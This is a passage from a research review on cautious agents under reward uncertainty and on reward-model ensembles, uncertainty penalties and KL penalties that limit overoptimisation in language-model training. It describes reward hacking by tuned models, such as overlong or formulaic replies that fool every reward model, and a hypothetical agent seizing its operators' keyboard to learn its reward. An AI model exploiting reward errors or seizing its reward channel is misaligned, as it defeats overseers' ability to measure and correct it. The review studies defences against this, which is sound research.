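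Caution can also favour action. In the factory that Brown and colleagues modelled, caution meant replacing parts, because leaving them alone could be very costly. Whether a cautious agent acts therefore depends on whether its reward hypotheses allow inaction to be harmful. The designer has to model that harm, which is easy to overlook because a robot standing still in a test environment rarely causes damage.

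### Dropping hypotheses and limiting losses

The simplest remedy is to ignore implausible hypotheses. In the delivery example, a robot that maximises its average return over the worst 5% of hypotheses will set out when its route passes as many as 17 unfamiliar features, compared with four under maximin. It is less cautious because independent weights are rarely all bad at once. With k unfamiliar features, the average loss in the worst 5% grows roughly with the square root of k, while the worst possible loss grows in proportion to k.

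This improvement depends on the weights being independent. If a single unknown fact determined all the weights, so that they were always equal, the average over the worst 5% for 25 features would be about −19, almost as low as the maximin figure of −20. A designer who wrongly assumes independence will make the robot far too bold. Dropping a hypothesis also removes all protection if that hypothesis is true, as when the three-route robot draws no lava sample and takes the shortcut.

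Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose a different approach, in which an agent considers how its actions affect others who will use the environment after it. One of their rules penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than they would have been in the initial state, but gives it no credit for leaving them better off. When the agent finishes in state s′, the rule adds this term to its reward:

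γ × α × Σ P(V) × min{ V(s′), V(s₀) }

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the return others can expect from a given state. P(V) is its probability, s₀ is the initial state, and α determines how much the agent cares about the effect on others.

We can adapt this rule to the three-route example by treating each reward hypothesis as one V and staying put as the initial state. Suppose the proxy reward is correct if the terrain is harmless, so it gives the known path 6 and the shortcut 9. The average loss, counting only hypotheses with a negative return, is 0.05 for the known path and 1.0 for the shortcut. Without discounting, the scores are:

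stay put: 0

known path: 6 − 0.05α

shortcut: 9 − α

The robot takes the shortcut if α is below about 3.2, takes the known path if α is between 3.2 and 120, and stays put only if α is above 120. The rule avoids inaction here because the proxy still rewards the robot for reaching the target and because the penalty accounts for how likely each loss is.

The rule can still favour leaving things alone. In one of the paper's examples, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it for the others. If that agent maximises the others' average return, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the lowest return, it minimises the distance to the furthest agent. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one agent and the gains to the others don't count. For the same reason, the penalty would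 give a robot no incentive to put out a fire that was already burning when it arrived.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues discuss several other drawbacks:

- The agent can cause harm and then do just enough good to cancel it, because the rule compares only the totals under each value function.
- The penalty applies only when the agent finishes, so the agent may have a reason never to finish. They prove that this doesn't happen if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and some policy always finishes.
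- The rule needs a realistic distribution over value functions, and they don't attempt to explain how to obtain one.
- Different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which is the problem of units again.

### Default behaviour and questions

A designer can also give the robot something competent to do when it is uncertain. A car could pull onto the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane, and the three-route robot could take the known path. But somebody has to supply a default that works wherever the robot might be.

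The most cautious default is to take only actions that a trusted person has taken in exactly the same state. Cohen and Hutter say this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. But in a complex environment an agent rarely sees the same state twice, and if the environment changes, a previously safe action may become unsafe. A default therefore has to cover new situations, and the designer needs some reason to trust it there.

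Asking a person deals with the uncertainty directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to correcting misspecified objectives. In the gridworld study, each query offered a few candidate reward functions, and the simulated person chose the one that produced the best behaviour in a given grid. With five grids in each batch and five queries per batch, identifying the true reward function took six queries and 30 answers. With ten grids in each batch, it took one query and ten answers. When each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen, it took about 40 answers.

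These figures are optimistic because the simulated person worked from the true reward function. Liampas points out that a real person doesn't know that function either and would find it very hard to judge candidates from their weights. He suggests showing people the behaviour each candidate produces. Asking also takes time, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

Cohen and Hutter note that a human supervisor may also fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if we could trust her never to take those actions by accident herself. This is a reason to let her choose the action instead of asking her to approve the agent's choice.

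### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent combines worst-case planning with a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Its hypotheses are world-models. Each one predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive, so the agent's uncertainty about the reward is part of its uncertainty about the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step:

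1. The agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of the posterior.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return over those models is highest. That lowest return is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
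4. If the mentor's return exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w(μ) and w(μ_E) are their prior probabilities, then

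probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

The proof uses the same mechanism that kept the delivery robot at home. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. If β is high enough, μ_E stays among the models the agent keeps. Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses an action with a positive pessimistic value or, if there is none, lets the mentor choose. This fails only if misleading evidence lowers the probability of μ, and with it that of μ_E, so far that the agent drops μ_E. The chance that the probability of the true model, μ, ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, w(μ), is at most 1%.

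The designer needs only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognise E, so that the agent's hypotheses include μ_E. She doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, and the reward doesn't have to penalise it. The result is therefore relevant to disasters that she left out of the reward function.

As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent avoids every action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that recognising such actions is within the same computational limit.

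Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent does not remain stuck. In the long run, its own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's would, and the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero. If the mentor's behaviour still looked better under some plausible model, the agent would keep asking and learn from the results. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

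### What the mentor's guarantee costs

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose the true world-model has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and μ_E is a thousand times less likely than that. To keep the chance of causing E below 1%, the agent must keep models that cover 99.999999% of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone first, so that the true model becomes more probable. If that raised its probability to one half, covering 99.9995% of the posterior would be enough.

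In a post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if its level of pessimism, β, were high enough for us to be confident it is safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and it may never become much better than a person. A more complicated event also requires a higher β.

The three-route example shows the benefits and limits of a mentor. With β at 0.95 or above, the robot keeps the lava hypothesis and plans to stay put. If it knows that the mentor would take the known path, it has about an 8% chance of deferring at each decision. This assumes that returns are rescaled so that −20 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1, and that the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest. If the mentor takes the known path and the return is 6, the robot learns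 that the terrain is harmless and takes the shortcut from then on.

But the safety theorem requires far more than three hypotheses, including one in which the known path returns 6 and crossing the unfamiliar terrain still ends all reward forever. A robot that keeps this hypothesis won't take the shortcut until the mentor has taken it first. Following the known path can't rule the hypothesis out, because that path never crosses the terrain. So at the levels of β where the guarantee is strong, the agent can improve on the mentor by choosing better among kinds of action that have a precedent, as in the coin example, but not by trying something new.

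The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing an unprecedented disaster is just as unlikely to produce an equally simple unprecedented success, such as reaching the pot of gold. If an unprecedented emergency called for an unprecedented response, the agent would have to rely on the mentor. The guarantee also no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it, even if repeating the event would be harmful.

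The results rest on several assumptions:

- The true world-model must be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's answer is to include every model that a computer could simulate, which makes the calculation intractable.
- The model of the mentor must include the mentor's actual policy, and the rewards that the agent receives must always stay above some small positive number.
- The agent must observe its reward as it acts. A robot that has only a designer's proxy, as in Lavaland, gets no such feedback about the true reward.
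- The promises about performance hold only in the limit. Nothing bounds how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many times it asks along the way, and Cohen and Hutter explain that no such bound on total regret is possible in environments where one mistake can be irreversible.

In return, unlike most earlier work on avoiding unspecified failures, the theory doesn't require the environment to repeat its states or allow recovery from mistakes.

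Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that much less pessimism might be enough to prevent some disasters. Suppose an agent thinks its reward might reflect how satisfied its operators are, or might depend only on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that maximises expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations would expect little reward from seizing it, because that would not satisfy the operators. Cohen thinks this would take a much lower β than the theorem requires for a strong guarantee. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and they advise giving more weight to the danger than to the suggestion that mild pessimism would prevent it.

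## Tests on learned reward models for language models

Developers who train a language model on people's preferences face the robot's problem on a larger scale. They train a reward model on comparisons, then optimise against its scores in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the developer adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score higher.

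The reward model's score is a proxy reward, so a test needs a separate measure of output quality. People could rate the outputs, but most researchers use a larger "gold" reward model, or tasks such as arithmetic in which a program can check the answer. In a typical test, the gold score first rises along with the proxy score and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a stage called overoptimisation.

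The usual measure of optimisation strength is the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, this divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 responses, 5.2 for 512 and 8.4 for 12,500.

Most of the tests below use a reward model ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same task. The developer can optimise the models' mean score, their minimum score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. Suppose five reward models score three responses. P is good, Q exploits an error that four of the five models have, and R exploits an error that all five have.

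| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 4, −3 | 2.6 | −3 | −1.3 |
| R | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks Q above P, while the minimum and the variance penalty rank it below. All three rules put R first.

### Does disagreement measure uncertainty?

Each member of an ensemble is one reward hypothesis, and ideally the members would be independent samples from the reward posterior. Real ensembles fall well short of this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

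An ensemble of five is also small enough to miss unlikely hypotheses. In the three-route example, even five independent samples would miss the lava hypothesis 77% of the time, and five members that always agreed would miss it 95% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much the shared pretraining matters. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons from the training distribution, the 25 models in each group had nearly the same accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

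The models diverged once Eisenstein and colleagues used them to choose responses. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, for both summaries and dialogue. When one reward model chose a response, others from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. Using larger models did not close this gap. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. An ensemble whose members share a pretraining run therefore understates the uncertainty about the responses that optimisation selects.

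Pretraining several models is expensive, so many developers use cheaper estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them:

- several small output networks on top of one frozen language model
- several sets of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable additions to the layers of a language model
- dropout, which runs one model repeatedly with random parts of its final representation switched off
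- a single linear output layer with a Gaussian posterior over its weights

The last of these needs no ensemble. It measures uncertainty about a response with features z as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H summarises how the paired responses differed in the training comparisons. Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of distance in their pessimistic penalty.

Each method gives a response a score and a margin of error. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. Its ranking score goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones. The study trained reward models on three datasets, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons.

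The Bayesian linear layer came first in most settings but fell behind the small output networks on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model, and did worse than adapters and dropout when it had not. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers.

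In the two models that *RewardUQ* examined for calibration, the predicted probability that a person prefers one response was off by less than 0.1 on average, and the confidence bounds missed by less than 0.01. But these figures describe ordinary comparisons. The study deliberately trained no language model against its reward models, to isolate the quality of the estimates. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models also looked alike on ordinary comparisons, so good calibration there doesn't show that the uncertainty will be high where a language model finds an error to exploit.

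### The minimum and the mean

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

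In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, an ensemble of five 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance led to no overoptimisation with either set of labels, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. In PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty gave the best final scores, though some overoptimisation remained.

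The mean seems to have done worse because, without a variance penalty, the language model moved towards responses like Q, which only some members overrate. With noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and three did noticeably worse. In Coste and colleagues' PPO tests, the minimum matched or beat the average single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty, although they warn that its conservatism can reduce performance.

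Eisenstein and colleagues found less support for using the minimum. They trained their dialogue and Reddit-summary reward models on people's preferences rather than a gold model's, and combined the ensemble members' scores using the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, or the minimum. The minimum did worse than the others overall, even though they had anchored the members' scores to remove arbitrary offsets.

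One possible reason is that the minimum depends on a single member. Suppose the errors of five members are independent and Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every response. The minimum then lowers every score by 1.16σ on average. This shift alone doesn't change how the responses rank, but the remaining error has a variance of 0.45σ², compared with 0.20σ² for the mean, so the minimum gives noisier scores. It can help only if the members disagree more about bad responses than about good ones. The evidence that this happens often enough to help comes from Coste and colleagues' simulated preferences, and is strongest where they added label noise.

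### When every member makes the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward model ensembles generalised better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one, and that both kinds beat a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Language models tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Dialogue models overused formulaic answer formats. In one dialogue example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

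We can write the score that member k gives a response as

score = true reward + b + eₖ

where b is an error that all members share and eₖ is the member's own error. If the members' own errors are independent, then for an ensemble of K members

variance of the mean's error = variance of b + (variance of e)/K

If the shared error and each member's own error both have variance 1, a single reward model has an error variance of 2. Averaging five members reduces it to 1.2, and no number of members can reduce it below 1. The disagreement between members depends only on their own errors, so a shared error does not affect it. Neither taking the minimum across members nor penalizing their variance can therefore remove R from the top of the ranking.

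When ensemble members are pretrained with different seeds, they no longer share some of their errors, so disagreement can reveal them. But the members in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments were still pretrained on the same corpus and learned from the same preferences. If annotators tend to favour long answers, every member will learn to favour them too. Coste and colleagues could not have detected this kind of bias in their experiments, because the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results.

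### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A penalty on unfamiliar responses does not need the members to disagree, so in principle it can catch an error that they all share. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply one to best-of-N sampling with a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from a response, using ordinary responses from the language model as training data. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those, and the size of its error serves as the penalty:

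adjusted score = score − λ × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

The method reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards prediction errors to encourage exploration. Miao and colleagues give a related justification for their own penalty on distance from familiar responses. If the reward model's weights are accurate in familiar directions, the model can overrate a response by at most an amount proportional to that distance.

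Yu and colleagues used a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the predictor only on its answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then tested it on GSM8K and on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The last of these is not mainly about mathematics. The table gives the share of correct answers, first at the best value of N and then at N = 512:

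| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline at large N. Peak accuracy was also higher with the penalty than with the reward model alone, so the penalty did not reduce ordinary performance on these tasks. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the combined method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

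On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty did better alone than with the reward model, whose scores had become misleading. This supports staying close to familiar behaviour when the proxy reward is poor, but the penalty didn't make the reward model usable on these benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues compared two responses to show what the penalty favours. The reward model ranked a long, step-by-step solution first out of 1,000, although its answer was wrong and it lacked the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place and moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. They conclude that the penalty favours responses that match familiar patterns. That works well when typical responses are correct, but a wrong answer in the usual format could look just as familiar, and the penalty makes an excellent but unusual solution harder to select.

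The strength of the penalty was not critical on GSM8K. With the scores and penalties on a common scale, accuracy at N = 512 was between about 80% and 81% for any λ from 0.6 up to selection by the penalty alone. The choice of features mattered more, since accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75% when the network had to predict the output of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features. Larger predictors tended to do slightly worse, apparently because they could predict the features of unusual responses too. These results come from one study with one language model, and the main comparison uses one reward model.

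### Discounting uncertain rewards

An agent can also shrink uncertain rewards instead of subtracting a penalty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tests this in gridworlds and with simulated walking robots, not with language models. The agent scores each action as

average estimated value / (1 + λ(ασ + βτ))

where σ is the disagreement between several estimates of the action's value and τ is the disagreement between annotators, who were simulated. The constants α, β and λ set how much each kind of disagreement counts. Unlike a variance penalty, this rule can never turn a positive value negative.

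In the largest grid, traps gave a misleading reward of 4 and the goal gave 10. Over the last 100 episodes of training, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the cautious agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. The standard agent's mean reward was 165.87, and the cautious agent's was 1.23. Singha calls this drop intentional, because the cautious agent gives up the reward from the traps.

The cautious agent probably avoided the traps partly by failing to do the task. The standard agent's 43 trap visits per episode earned it about 172, more than its whole reward, while the cautious agent's 2.7 visits earned about 11. If the cautious agent had also reached the goal regularly, its mean reward should have been well above 1.23, unless it lost much more reward on its steps than the standard agent did. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because another table in the paper reports 10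 trap visits, not 274, for the cautious agent in a grid of the same size over the last 100 episodes.

Singha explicitly assumes that the expected error in the proxy reward is bounded by a function that increases with the two kinds of disagreement. This assumption therefore excludes cases where every estimate and every annotator shares a large error. The paper is a single-author preprint.

### How much the KL penalty already does

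A KL penalty limits reward hacking without any measure of uncertainty. In Coste and colleagues' tests with noisy labels, a KL weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation with a single reward model but considerably lowered the final gold score. With an ensemble, using either the minimum reward or a variance penalty, a KL weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably lower the score. On this evidence, the main benefit of the ensemble is that it lets the developer use a much weaker KL penalty.

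Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the two methods complement each other. They point out that a KL penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, and that a developer wants the language model to move away from its starting point when the improvement is certain. With a better reward model, they got more reward at the same KL divergence.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, combine the two ideas by making the KL penalty stronger where reward models disagree. (The same researchers developed RAPO, which also uses the variance of the scores.) For each response y, the objective is

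reward(y) − σ²(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the reference policy and σ² is the variance of the reward estimate. A plain KL penalty uses the same weight for every response.

They first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against the mean of ten reward models, and judged it with a larger reward model. In six further tests, they asked a language model such as Gemini for a range of scores from 1 to 100 that a diverse population might give a text. They drew the training reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the true reward. For each combination they trained 80 policies with each method, and measured how often a policy did no better than the reference policy:

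| Language model | Source of reward | Risk, plain | Risk, weighted | Mean reward, plain | Mean reward, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% | 29.21 | 29.25 |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% | 33.09 | 33.06 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% | 45.97 | 45.98 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% | 28.37 | 28.36 |
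| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% | 32.12 | 32.13 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% | 46.01 | 46.00 |

The weighted penalty lowered the risk in every row by making the results more consistent. With GPT-2, for example, the variance of the true reward across the 80 policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The differences in mean reward were small enough that they could be due to chance.

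The first row is the most informative because its judge was a separate model. In the other six, the training reward was the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, so the test excluded shared errors by design. Training also produced little improvement to protect. If the results were roughly Gaussian, the means, variances and risks together imply that training raised the true reward by at most about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale.

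The comparison may also favour the weighted method. In the paper's algorithm, the KL penalty has a weight of 1 in the plain version and σ² in the weighted version. A score range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the weighted policies may have had a much stronger penalty overall. A stronger penalty keeps policies closer to the reference and would make their results more alike even if the penalty ignored which responses were uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues found that the advantage shrank when they narrowed the permitted range of scores, which they attribute to smaller differences in uncertainty between responses. But a narrower range also lowers the average weight, which could shrink the advantage too. Testing a plain penalty with the same average strength would separate the two explanations. So far, the evidence comes from a single preprint.

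### Can conservative training make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that stays closer to its reference during one stage of training exploits the reward model more in the next. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each version used a different value of β, the parameter that sets how strongly DPO keeps the model near its reference policy. They then optimised each version against the mean score of three small reward models while checking its answers on GSM8K.

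To measure damage, they divide the proxy reward and the true reward each by its value at the first step, then add up the gap between them over the whole run, counting only the steps where it is positive. The totals were 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest. Their explanation is that a high β makes responses less varied, which makes the reward models disagree more about them, and optimisation then exploits the disagreement.

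Most of the other measurements do not fit that explanation. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three values of β. The most conservative model's responses were closest to the reward models' training data, although the paper's conclusion gives distance from that data as the cause. The paper also states a proposition that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof derives the opposite. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

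The measure of damage is doubtful. The gap was negative for most of the training, and at the lowest β it reached −3 million. This could happen if the model answered every question in the first check wrongly. The formula would then divide later accuracy by only the tiny constant, about 0.00000012, that it adds to avoid dividing by zero, so an accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The gap would be large and negative whenever the model got anything right, and the measure would count those steps as zero damage. The least conservative model would then look safe for reasons unrelated to hacking.

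The second stage of training also differed between the three models, because the strength of its KL penalty depended on β. Three totals fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation in this workshop paper is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need more values of β, more models and more tasks.

Their question is still reasonable, because staying close to a reference policy in one stage doesn't guarantee that a later stage will start where its reward model is reliable, especially if the two stages learn from different data. But the experiment varied only the pull towards the reference. The second stage optimised the plain mean of the three reward models, so the experiment didn't test whether using the minimum or adding a variance penalty would have prevented the damage.
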